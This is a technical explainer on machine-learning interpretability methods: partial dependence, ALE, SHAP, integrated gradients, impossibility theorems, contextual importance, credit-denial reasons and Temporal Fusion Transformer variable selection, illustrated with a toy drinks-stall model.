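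An analyst who knows which features interact can plot them together. The joint partial dependence of $a$ and $b$ is $10ab$, which is the whole model. Friedman used such a plot for a model that predicts the titanium content of garnets. The prediction hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest values, but depended on it more as zirconium increased. With many features, though, there are too many pairs to inspect.

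### Separate curves for separate regions

Regional methods look for groups of cases in which one curve per feature is adequate. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024) presents a Python package that automates this search. For each feature, the package first calculates importance, which is the spread of the average curve, and heterogeneity, which is the spread of the individual effects around that curve. Both are in the units of the prediction. In the model $10ab$, feature $a$ has an importance of 0 and a heterogeneity of 10, so a ranking by this kind of importance alone would put $a$ at the bottom.

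For each feature with high heterogeneity, Effector tests conditions on the other features, such as "working day = no", and keeps the one that lowers heterogeneity most. It can split the resulting groups again. Splitting $a$'s curve by the value of $b$ produces one rising and one falling line, each with an importance of 10 and a heterogeneity of 0.

Besides lowering heterogeneity, a split must increase the share of variance in the model's predictions that the chosen curves reproduce when added together. The package accepts the split only if this share rises by at least one percentage point. For $10ab$, the average curves reproduce none of the variance, and splitting $a$ by $b$ brings the share to 100%. Splitting $b$ by $a$ as well would add nothing, because the two splits describe the same interaction.

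Gkolemis and colleagues tested Effector on a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. One average curve per feature reproduced 70.3% of the variance in the network's predictions. Hour of day had the highest importance, 122 rentals, and the highest heterogeneity, 96. Effector split the hour curve by working day, then split the working days by year and the other days by temperature, which reduced the heterogeneity to 55. The curve has two commuting peaks on working days and one leisure peak on other days. Splitting the hour curve added 18.7 percentage points to the variance reproduced. Splitting the temperature curve added another 1.1 and brought the total to 90.2%. Effector rejected splits of the working-day and year curves, which would have added 5.5 and 2.6 points on their own but added nothing once the hour curve was split.

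The remaining 9.8% is useful because a partial dependence plot alone does not show how much of the model it leaves out. The figure describes fidelity to the model, not the model's accuracy. Regional curves also rely on a few simple rules being able to describe the interactions. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), which set out the general framework for such splits, found that it works well if the interactions are not too local and the cases fall into groups with similar effects. A different model fitted to the same data may have different effects and need different regions.

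### Correlated features and impossible inputs

Partial dependence recovered the price effect at a stall with promotions on all high-price days and no others only because the formula also applies to days that never occurred. Half of the predictions behind each point on the curve combine a price with a promotion status that never occurred at that price. A model trained on that stall's records would have learned nothing about such days. Strong correlation between features is enough to cause this problem, as it is with permutation importance. For example, if the records included the month, the temperature curve would involve predictions for January days at 28 degrees.

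Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, demonstrates the problem with 200 cases in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are almost equal and the outcome is $x_1 + x_2^2$. A decision tree with 100 end points fitted the data well, but its partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was far too high at low values of $x_1$. This happened because the curve averaged in predictions for cases with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, which did not exist in the data and for which the tree overestimated the outcome. Apley then trained a neural network on each of 50 fresh samples. For many of the samples, the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful.

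Apley's alternative is accumulated local effects (ALE), which he later published with Zhu. It replaces large changes in a feature with many small ones:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals, usually with about the same number of cases in each.
2. For each case in an interval, predict twice, once with the feature at the interval's lower edge and once at its upper edge. Leave the other features unchanged.
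3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest.
5. Shift the curve so that its mean over the data is zero.

With $z_0, z_1, \dots$ as the edges of the intervals and $n_k$ cases in interval $k$, the curve at the upper edge of interval $K$ is

$$\text{ALE}_j(z_K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \text{ in } k} \left[ f\left(z_k, x_{-j}^{(i)}\right) - f\left(z_{k-1}, x_{-j}^{(i)}\right) \right] - \text{constant}$$

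For the stall's temperature, the differences are −20 between 8 and 18 degrees and +20 between 18 and 28. They accumulate to 0, −20 and 0 at 8, 18 and 28 degrees, and centring changes these values to +10, −10 and +10. The resulting curve is the partial dependence curve minus its mean of 110.

The subtraction in step 2 separates the effects of correlated features. In Apley's example, both predictions for a case contain the same $x_2^2$, so it cancels and leaves only the change in $x_1$. Because each case moves only within its own interval, the model rarely has to predict for inputs far from its training data. The ALE curves for both the tree and the neural networks were close to the true effects.

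ALE also takes less computation, because it needs two predictions per case, whereas partial dependence needs one per case for every point on the curve. For a model of income trained on 30,162 people, an ALE curve took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence curve with 100 points took about 9 minutes. The two curves were nearly identical, so correlation among features does not always distort partial dependence. In both, the predicted chance of a high income rose with age until about 50 and then declined.

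The price of staying near the data is that an ALE curve can mix a feature's effect with its correlations when there is an interaction. Apley considers the model $f = x_1 x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution and have a correlation of $\rho$. The slope with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$. Among cases with $x_1 = z$, the average of $x_2$ is $\rho z$, and accumulating these slopes gives

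$$\text{ALE}_1(x_1) = \frac{\rho\,(x_1^2 - 1)}{2}$$

(Apley's preprint omits the division by 2.) The curve is U-shaped if the correlation is positive, although for any fixed $x_2$ the prediction is a straight line in $x_1$. The partial dependence curve is flat at zero. Apley doubts that either curve is more meaningful, because an analyst should not interpret single-feature curves in isolation when there is a strong interaction. However, *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that Grömping argued in 2020 that partial dependence is conceptually sounder.

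Small steps also can't separate the effects of features that always change together. Ewald and colleagues give the example of the model $x_1 - x_2$ with two identical columns. The ALE curve for $x_1$ rises with a slope of 1, just like the partial dependence curve, because step 2 changes one column and leaves the other unchanged. Both curves correctly describe the function, but in real cases the two columns are always equal, so the prediction is always 0.

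More data helps ALE in particular, because each interval needs enough cases for a stable average. In simulations, *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) found that sample size strongly affected the error of ALE curves. The choice between training data and held-out data made a negligible difference to the bias of either method.

### From a curve to a score, but not back

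An analyst can calculate an importance score from an effect curve. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) derives such scores from both ALE and partial dependence. The simplest is the curve's standard deviation. It is 10 for all three of the stall's curves, so an analyst couldn't reconstruct any of them from that score.

Friedman's article, which presents both an importance score and partial dependence, illustrates how the score loses the direction of a feature's effect. To test the score, he simulated a linear outcome with ten features whose coefficients were −1, +2, −3 and so on up to +10. On a scale with the top feature at 100, the three largest average scores were 100.0, 90.3 and 80.0, close to the true proportions of 10, 9 and 8. The ranking was correct in all ten trials. But the scores do not show that the second-ranked feature lowers the outcome while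 the first and third raise it. Friedman recommended using the scores to choose which features to plot, then reading their effects from the plots.

Curve-based scores miss effects that cancel out, such as the effect of $a$ in the model $10ab$. Like variance shares, they also do not measure accuracy, so price would still score 10 in the faulty model where its permutation importance was −200.

### Effects on the prediction and effects in the world

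Even a perfectly accurate effect curve describes the model, and the model may have learned a pattern that would not survive a change in policy. Suppose a seaside stall sells more in high season, and its owner also charges more then. Actual sales are

$$\text{sales} = 100 - 10p + 30s$$

where $p$ is −1 for a low price and +1 for a high one, and $s$ is −1 in low season and +1 in high season. The seasons are equally long. The owner charges the high price on 90% of high-season days and 10% of low-season days.

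A forecaster whose only input is the price will learn to predict 86 sales at the low price and 114 at the high price. Its effect curve rises by 28, although raising the price on any given day lowers sales by 20. The curve correctly describes how the forecaster works, and the forecasts are reasonable as long as the owner prices as usual. But if the owner raises the price on a low-season day because of the curve, sales will fall from 80 to 60 while the forecast rises from 86 to 114.

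If the forecaster also had the season as an input and learned the formula correctly, its partial dependence curve for price would fall from 110 to 90, which is the true effect. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) points out that the formula for partial dependence is identical to one that the computer scientist Judea Pearl derived for estimating causal effects from observational data. The curve therefore has a causal meaning if the model predicts well and its other features meet the back-door criterion. This criterion requires that none of those features be a consequence of the feature of interest, and that together they account for every common cause of that feature and the outcome.

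These are strong requirements, and no amount of data on the model's inputs and outputs can show that they are met. Zhao and Hastie apply them to air pollution and house prices in Boston. Curves from three kinds of model were largely flat until pollution reached a certain level, then dropped. Pollution plausibly does not cause the other features, such as distance to the city centre, but Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is a real effect or the result of a common cause missing from the data.

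Intervening on one feature can also change other features. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) shows that partial dependence corresponds to a direct effect, in which the other features keep the values they had before the intervention. If the stall's owner responds to every price rise by launching a promotion, the direct effect of the rise is −20, but the total effect, which includes the promotion's effect, is zero.

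Qingyuan Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on “Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models”*, gives an extreme example. A model has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, which look like independent coin flips with values −1 and +1, and its prediction is simply $X_2$. The effect curve of $X_1$ is flat. But $X_2$ may be the product of $X_1$ and a hidden third coin flip, in which case reversing $X_1$ would also reverse $X_2$ and therefore the prediction. The data look the same either way. Zhao concludes that explanations of a model are really meaningful only if they are causal. This seems too strong for a programmer checking how a function responds to its inputs, but it is right for an owner about to change a price.

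The online fashion retailer Zalando faces this problem on a large scale. In *Causal Forecasting for Pricing*, Schultz, Stephan and colleagues (2023) simulated about 4,500 articles under a pricing rule that offered larger discounts when seasonal demand was low. They compared an ordinary transformer, a type of neural network, with a forecaster built from three such networks. The first predicts demand without seeing future discounts, the second predicts the discount, and the third learns how demand responds when the discount differs from its predicted value.

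Under the usual pricing rule, the transformer had an average forecast error of 11.5 and the three-part model 10.0, which was not a significant difference. Their errors in estimating the effect of price were much further apart, at 45.8 and 25.0. A version without the network for discounts had the largest error, 89.1, so a partial correction can increase the error.

Schultz and colleagues also tested both forecasters on real sales during Cyber Week, when discounts are unusually large. When the training data included earlier Cyber Weeks, the ordinary transformer had the lower demand error in all three years tested. When those weeks were removed, the three-part model did clearly better in 2020 and 2022, and the two were about equal in 2019. Good forecasts under familiar prices are weak evidence that a model has learned how a new price would affect demand. The experiments measured the size of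 the errors but not their direction, so they do not show how often the ordinary transformer would have predicted that a higher price would raise sales.

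## Contributions to a single prediction

Effect curves cover a range of feature values, but someone looking at one forecast often wants to know only why it was higher or lower than usual. Suppose the drinks stall charges the high price on a cold day of 8 degrees, with no promotion. The model predicts 100 − 10 − 10 + 20 = 100 sales, 10 below its average prediction of 110. Price contributes −10 to the difference, promotion −10 and temperature +10.

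These three numbers are contributions. "Temperature pushed the forecast up by 10" means that the temperature term, which is 20 on this day, is 10 above its average over all days. That average is the baseline, and a different baseline can change the size or sign of the contribution.

Subtracting averages is enough for the stall because its formula is additive. If features interact, part of the difference comes from several features jointly, and the analyst needs a rule for dividing it among them.

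### Shapley values

The usual rule is the Shapley average from game theory, which SAGE applies to reductions in error. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to the prediction itself and call the results SHAP values. Let $v(S)$ be the prediction when the model knows only the features in the set $S$, and let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features. The contribution of feature $j$ is

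$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\right]$$

The bracket is the change in the prediction when the value of feature $j$ is added to the values of the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. With three features, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair.

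At the stall, learning that the day is cold adds 10 sales wherever it comes in the order, so its average contribution is +10. Order matters in the model $10ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are each −1 or +1. Suppose both are +1, so the prediction is 10, and the baseline is 0. Learning the first feature leaves the expected prediction at 0, because the other could still have either sign, and learning the second raises it to 10. Each feature comes second in half of the orderings, so each gets an average contribution of +5.

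Lundberg and Lee prove that, once $v$ is fixed, only one set of additive contributions satisfies three axioms:

- **Local accuracy:** the baseline and the contributions add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the input gets a contribution of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, its contribution does not fall.

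Some simpler methods do not satisfy consistency. According to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), the Saabas method, an earlier approach for decision trees, satisfies the first two axioms but not the third.

Local accuracy puts contributions in the units of the prediction, so a contribution of +10 adds ten drinks to it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this property completeness and credits it with giving meaning to the size and sign of a contribution. But that meaning applies only to the gap between this prediction and the baseline. None of the axioms compares a cold day with a slightly warmer one. Consistency, which sounds closest to a statement about effects, compares two models on the same case.

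### What the model predicts without a feature

Most models cannot make a prediction from an incomplete input, so the analyst has to define $v(S)$. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists three common definitions, where $\bar S$ stands for the absent features:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right], \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right], \qquad v_{\text{fixed}}(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S})$$

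Marginal sampling draws the absent values from the data regardless of the known values, while conditional sampling draws them only from cases that match the known values. The fixed version takes them from a single reference input $x'$. Marginal and conditional sampling give the same results in the drinks stall example because its features are independent.

They differ for the seaside stall, where sales are $100 - 10p + 30s$ and the owner charges the high price on 90% of high-season days and 10% of low-season days. A model that has learned this formula predicts 120 sales on a high-season day with the high price.

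| Treatment of absent features | Baseline | Contribution of price | Contribution of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal sampling | 100 | −10 | +30 |
| Conditional sampling | 100 | +6 | +14 |
| Fixed reference: low season, low price | 80 | −20 | +60 |
| Causal version | 100 | −6 | +26 |

Every row adds up to 120, but price has a positive contribution in the row that uses conditional sampling. There, a high price suggests high season, so learning the price alone raises expected sales from 100 to 114. Learning the price when the season is already known lowers them from 122 to 120. Price's contribution is the average of +14 and −2, which is +6.

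Researchers disagree about whether SHAP values should use conditional or marginal expectations. Lundberg and Lee define them with conditional expectations and treat marginal sampling as an approximation that assumes independent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that marginal expectations are correct, because dropping a feature should be an intervention on the model's input and not an observation about the world. In their view, the SHAP software was already computing the right quantity, and researchers who tried to bring it closer to the conditional definition made it worse.

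*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes the version in the last row of the table. It uses knowledge of the causal relationships between features to explain their total effect on the prediction. At the seaside stall, the season influences the price but not the reverse, so setting the season also changes the usual price, while setting the price gives no information about the season.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the question is how a model uses its inputs. The marginal version gives price the same sign as in the formula and assigns zero contribution to a column that the model ignores. However, like partial dependence, marginal sampling evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur.

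Using a fixed reference avoids sampling, but the contributions then depend heavily on which reference is chosen. On the stall's cold day, temperature contributes +20 compared with a mild day and 0 compared with a hot one. A common shortcut is to use the average of every feature as the reference. Lundberg and Lee note that this is an approximation that assumes a linear model and independent features. The stall's average temperature is 18 degrees, which is at the bottom of the U. With that reference, temperature contributes +20 on cold and hot days and 0 on mild days, so it never contributes negatively.

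### Integrated gradients

Neural networks allow another calculation, because their slopes are easy to compute. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, which follow a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and accumulate the slope along the way:

$$\text{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\left(x' + \alpha(x - x')\right)d\alpha$$

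For an image, the baseline might be a black picture. For the stall's cold day, the baseline can be a mild day, assuming the formula holds at all temperatures. As the temperature falls from 18 degrees on the mild day to 8 on the cold day, the slope goes steadily from 0 to −4 sales per degree, averaging −2. The temperature change is −10 degrees, so the contribution is −2 × −10 = +20 sales.

The contribution is positive even though the slope is negative along the whole path, because the path runs from the baseline towards colder weather. The sign of a contribution depends on both the slopes and which side of the baseline the input lies on.

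If the baseline is a hot day, the slopes on the two sides of the U cancel and the contribution is 0. An analyst can also average the contribution over many baselines. If the baselines are the stall's own temperatures in their usual proportions, the average is 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 20 + 1/4 × 0 = +10, the same as the SHAP value.

Integrated gradients satisfy completeness. They also depend only on the function that a network computes, so two networks with different internal structures but identical outputs get identical contributions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* notes that two other methods for neural networks, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, lack this second property.

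### Dependence plots and mean absolute SHAP

Contributions from many cases can reveal an effect's shape. A SHAP dependence plot has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. For the stall's temperature, the dots lie at +10, −10 and +10. They follow the partial dependence curve, shifted to average zero.

Interactions spread the dots in a SHAP dependence plot vertically. In the model $10ab$, half of the cases with $a = +1$ have a SHAP value of +5 for $a$, and the other half have −5. Colouring the dots by $b$ separates them into a rising line and a falling one, which form an X. The partial dependence curve of $a$ is flat, so the dependence plot is more informative here, but it still understates the size of the effect. With $b = +1$, changing $a$ from −1 to +1 raises the prediction by 20 but raises the SHAP value of $a$ by only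 10, because SHAP assigns half of the interaction's contribution to $b$.

Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, compared such plots with known answers. They generated an artificial series resembling electricity demand and trained a forecaster that can predict from subsets of its inputs. The plot for a multiplier that amplified the daily pattern had the expected X shape, and the plot for the hour of day showed the half sine wave built into the data. The plot for the month had the right general shape but too small an amplitude. They also found that a feature's contribution can change while its value stays the same. The same past demand had a higher SHAP value at night than during the day because the model predicts less demand at night.

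To get one number per feature, analysts usually average the absolute SHAP values over the data:

$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\phi_j^{(i)}\right|$$

The SHAP value for the stall's price is +10 on half of the days and −10 on the other half. Its average is 0 and its mean absolute value is 10. Promotion and temperature also have a mean absolute value of 10, so the three features tie again. Taking absolute values turns the signed contributions back into an importance score.

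Främling objects that an average of influences is not a measure of importance. In a random forest that predicted survival on the Titanic, gender received 48% of the total by mean absolute SHAP but 24% by permutation importance, although both methods ranked it first.

### The sign of a contribution is not the sign of an effect

Individual SHAP values do have signs, but the signs do not indicate what an increase in the feature would do.

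| Feature and current value | SHAP value | Slope at this value | Change in prediction after an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price, low | +10 | – | −20 (to high) |
| Promotion, none | −10 | – | +20 (to active) |
| Temperature, 8 degrees | +10 | −4 | −20 (to 18 degrees) |
| Temperature, 18 degrees | −10 | 0 | +20 (to 28 degrees) |
| Temperature, 28 degrees | +10 | +4 | +60 (to 38 degrees, outside the data) |

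Temperature has the same positive SHAP value at 8 and 28 degrees, but slightly warmer weather would lower the forecast at 8 degrees and raise it at 28. A SHAP value can also differ in sign from the slope when the relationship is a straight line. For example, a low price contributes +10 to predicted sales because it is below average, but raising the price would reduce predicted sales.

For price and promotion, the analyst can correct for this by checking whether the value is above or below average. A below-average price with a positive contribution implies that sales fall as the price rises. The same check happens to work for temperature at 8 and 28 degrees, but it gives no answer at 18, the average. It does not work for every model.

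### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that no such rule exists for a broad class of models and methods. Their argument has six premises:

1. The user wants to know how the prediction behaves when one feature moves within a certain distance of its current value, for example whether it rises or falls.
2. The user has to decide from the contributions for that one case, without querying the model.
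3. The method is complete, so the contributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline.
4. The method is linear. If a model is a sum of one-feature terms, each feature's contribution depends only on its own term and its own baseline values.
5. The feature varies continuously, and some baseline values lie outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.
6. The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with two straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

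SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. In an additive model, any method with these two properties must give each feature a contribution equal to its term minus the average of that term over the baseline. With the stall's days as the baseline, every such method therefore gives the cold day's temperature a contribution of +10.

From these premises, Bilodeau and colleagues derive that any local behaviour is compatible with any contribution. To illustrate the construction with the stall, suppose its formula stays the same between 3 and 13 degrees and only the model's predictions for mild days change.

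| Temperature term at 18 degrees | Average of the term | SHAP value at 8 degrees | Slope at 8 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 10 | +10 | −4 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | −4 |
| 40 | 30 | −10 | −4 |

The slope can also change without changing any SHAP value. Suppose the temperature term rises from 20 at 8 degrees to 24 at 9 degrees before falling to 0 at 18. The slope at 8 degrees is now positive, but every SHAP value stays the same because the stall's data include no days at 9 degrees.

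The main theorem restates this as a limit on how well a user can guess from the contributions whether the model is locally rising or falling. The user's chance of being right for the worst-case rising model and the chance for the worst-case falling model add up to at most 1. A coin flip gives the same total, with a chance of 1/2 for each.

SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements for methods, and the difficulty arises because it satisfies them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes a different claim when it summarises the paper as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

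Training may rarely produce these models. Bilodeau and colleagues address this objection first with a simple family of functions, $ax^n - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of $x^n$ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1, the contribution at $x = 1$ has a different sign from the slope for between a quarter and a half of the functions. This is true if the baseline values of $x$ average zero, but their statement omits that condition and fails without it. For example, with $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ for only about 2% of the functions.

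Their experiments are stronger evidence. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether the output was higher on average above or below the feature's current value. They then tried to predict this direction from whether the feature's contribution exceeded a threshold. SHAP and integrated gradients almost always performed close to random guessing. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method beat guessing on the images.

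This test uses the contribution without checking which side of the baseline the feature's value is on, so it would also give the wrong direction for the stall's price. That may partly explain why integrated gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum rather than its average. No value can lie below the minimum, so a steadily rising effect never gets a negative contribution. The experiments therefore show that the common reading of the sign is unreliable, but they do not test how well an analyst could do by combining contributions with the feature values.

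Bilodeau and colleagues also acknowledge that contributions do determine the effects in linear models, and that additional knowledge about the model could help with other models. The theorem doesn't cover dependence plots, because these combine contributions from many cases. A plot with enough days between 7 and 9 degrees would show the rise in the altered stall model.

Defenders of SHAP can also fairly say that it was designed to explain the gap from a baseline, not local behaviour, but people use it for both. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues interpreted Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival. But an input with a SHAP value of zero can still affect the prediction, as temperature does in the second row of the table above, where its slope is −4.

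They recommend defining the question and querying the model directly. For the stall's cold day, one extra prediction at 9 degrees shows how a degree of warming would change the model's output. Covering every combination of changes in several features takes many more predictions. In one of their examples, it takes about 20,000 predictions to detect, with a success rate above 90%, whether a model responds to small changes in ten features.

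### Contextual importance and utility

Främling's alternative reports two numbers for each feature of a case. The analyst varies the feature over its possible values, keeps the others fixed, and records the lowest and highest predictions, $y_{\min}$ and $y_{\max}$. If $Y_{\min}$ and $Y_{\max}$ are the extremes when all the features vary, the contextual importance (CI) and contextual utility (CU) are

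$$\text{CI}_j = \frac{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}{Y_{\max} - Y_{\min}}, \qquad \text{CU}_j = \frac{f(x) - y_{\min}}{y_{\max} - y_{\min}}$$

Importance is the share of the model's full prediction range that a feature can cover. Utility is where the current prediction falls between the worst and best predictions the feature can produce, if higher predictions are better. The stall's predictions range from 80 to 140, and each feature can move them by 20, so every importance is 1/3. Temperature has a utility of 1 on cold and hot days and 0 on mild ones.

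Främling defines contextual influence as the importance multiplied by (utility − 0.5), where 0.5 is a neutral level. For temperature on the cold day, it is 1/3 × 0.5 = 1/6 of the 60-sale range, or +10 sales, the same as the SHAP value. Importance and utility together, unlike a single contribution value, distinguish features that do not matter from those whose contribution is zero only because their value is average, like the grade in Främling's student example.

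For example, the Titanic model gave an eight-year-old boy a 63.6% chance of survival. The SHAP value for the number of siblings and spouses aboard was only about 1.5% of the value for age. Yet this input had a contextual importance of 0.256, against 0.637 for age, and a utility of 0.992, so changing it could have lowered his predicted chance considerably but could hardly have raised it.

A utility of 1 or 0 also helps with decisions, because 1 means that no change in the feature can raise the prediction and 0 means that none can lower it. Values in between do not show which way to change the feature to raise or lower the prediction. At 13 degrees, the stall's temperature has a utility of 0.25, but the owner would still need the curve to see that slight cooling raises the forecast and slight warming lowers it.

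Contextual importance depends on extreme values, even when they are rare. In Främling's model of high incomes, capital gains received 30% of the total importance with this method, compared with 10% with permutation and 14% with mean absolute SHAP. The extremes may also involve unrealistic combinations of features, for which the model's predictions are unreliable. Främling leaves that problem to further research.

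### Reasons for a credit denial

US lending law can require reasons for an individual decision, which a global importance ranking does not provide. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a consumer must give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. The statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)", according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*. Telling applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough.

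The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable methods for credit scores. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those who just passed. Other methods are acceptable if they produce substantially similar results. When a score is a sum of points, both methods measure each factor's contribution, but from different baselines.

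Suppose an invented lender requires 110 points and an applicant gets 108.

| Factor | Standard deviation across applicants | This applicant's points | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 20 | 62 | +2 | +9 |
| Income | 15 | 34 | −16 | −2 |
| Length of residence | 6 | 12 | −13 | −10 |

Payment history is the most important factor globally because it varies most between applicants. A lender that copied its reasons from the global ranking would list payment history first, even though this applicant scored above both averages on it. The principal reason is income when one average is the baseline and length of residence when the other is, and the commentary allows either method.

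According to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, the CFPB withdrew two circulars on denial notices in May 2025, including one about decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises amendments to Regulation B from April and May 2026, which concern discrimination claims, special credit programmes and data on small-business lending. The summary lists no change to the required statement of reasons.

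The rule does not require lenders to explain how a factor affected the decision. The commentary allows a notice to give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short. A list of reasons also does not show applicants what would get them approved. This applicant needs two more points and could get them with a better payment history, even though payment history was not a reason for the denial.

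## How the Temporal Fusion Transformer computes variable-selection weights

The scores, curves and contributions described so far come from methods that an analyst applies to a finished model. The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) instead computes weights for its inputs as part of every forecast. Lim, Arık and colleagues designed it to be both accurate and interpretable. They described it in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019), which appeared in the *International Journal of Forecasting* in 2021. On their four test datasets, the TFT's median forecasts had a loss 7% lower on average than those of the next best model.

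### Three groups of inputs

For each future step, such as each of the next 30 days of a product's sales, a TFT predicts several quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a level that sales should stay below 90% of the time. The forecast of quantile $q$, made at time $t$ for $\tau$ steps ahead, has the form

$$\hat y(q, t, \tau) = f_q\left(\tau,\; y_{t-k:t},\; z_{t-k:t},\; x_{t-k:t+\tau},\; s\right)$$

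Here $y$ is the target, the quantity to forecast, and $k$ is how many steps the model looks back. The inputs $z$, such as customer numbers, are known only up to the present. The inputs $x$, such as the day of the week or a planned promotion, are also known for future steps. The static inputs $s$, such as a store's location, never change.

The network sorts these inputs into three groups, each with its own variable-selection layer. Lim and colleagues' Retail dataset of grocery sales from the retailer Favorita has inputs in all three groups. The model uses 90 days of history to forecast the logarithm of one product's sales in one store for the next 30 days.

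| Group | Contents | Inputs in Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Facts that stay the same | 9, including product number, store number and city |
| Past | The target and all other changing inputs, up to the present | 11, including past sales, oil, promotion and holidays |
| Future | Inputs with known future values, over the forecast period | 8, including promotion, holidays and month |

An input with known future values belongs to two groups. Promotion, for example, has one set of weights for the past 90 days and another for the next 30.

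### From an input value to a selection weight

The network first turns each value into a vector of $d$ numbers. For a continuous variable such as the oil price, it uses a linear layer. For a categorical variable such as the store number, it looks up a learned vector for the category, called an embedding. In the Retail model, $d = 240$. Let $\xi_t^{(j)}$ be the vector for variable $j$ at time $t$.

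Many of the next steps use the same building block, the gated residual network (GRN). It takes a vector $a$ and, in some places, a second vector $c$ that supplies context:

$$\eta_2 = \text{ELU}(W_2 a + W_3 c + b_2), \qquad \eta_1 = W_1 \eta_2 + b_1$$

$$\text{GRN}(a, c) = \text{LayerNorm}\left(a + \text{GLU}(\eta_1)\right)$$

$$\text{GLU}(\gamma) = \sigma(W_4 \gamma + b_4) \odot (W_5 \gamma + b_5)$$

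The network learns the matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ in training. The ELU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and flattens negative ones, which lets the block represent curves as well as straight lines. The gated linear unit (GLU) then multiplies each number in the result by a gate $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The block adds the gated result to its input $a$, and layer normalisation puts the sum on a standard scale. If all the gates are close to 0, the input passes through almost unprocessed. The network can therefore skip non-linear processing where it does not help, for example on small or noisy datasets.

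Each variable has a GRN of its own, which the network reuses at every time step:

$$\tilde\xi_t^{(j)} = \text{GRN}_j\left(\xi_t^{(j)}\right)$$

A separate, joint GRN computes the weights. Its input is $\Xi_t$, the vectors $\xi_t^{(j)}$ of all the variables in the group placed end to end, together with a context vector $c_s$ that summarises the static inputs. (The static group's own layer does without this context.) The joint GRN produces one score $u_j$ per variable, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

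$$v_t = \text{Softmax}\left(\text{GRN}_v(\Xi_t, c_s)\right), \qquad \text{Softmax}(u)_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_i e^{u_i}}$$

Finally, the layer multiplies each variable's processed vector by its weight and adds up the results:

$$\tilde\xi_t = \sum_j v_t^{(j)}\, \tilde\xi_t^{(j)}$$

Suppose a TFT for the drinks stall has price, promotion and temperature in its future group. The scores and the two-number vectors below are invented.

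| Variable | Score $u$ | $e^u$ | Weight | Processed vector | Weight × vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2.72 | 0.665 | (2, −1) | (1.33, −0.67) |
| Promotion | 0 | 1.00 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| Temperature | −1 | 0.37 | 0.090 | (−1, 3) | (−0.09, 0.27) |
| Total | | 4.09 | 1 | | (1.24, 0.58) |

Temperature has a negative score but a positive weight, because $e^u$ is positive for every $u$. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all three would leave the weights unchanged. The rest of the network receives only the total, (1.24, 0.58), not the three vectors that add up to it.

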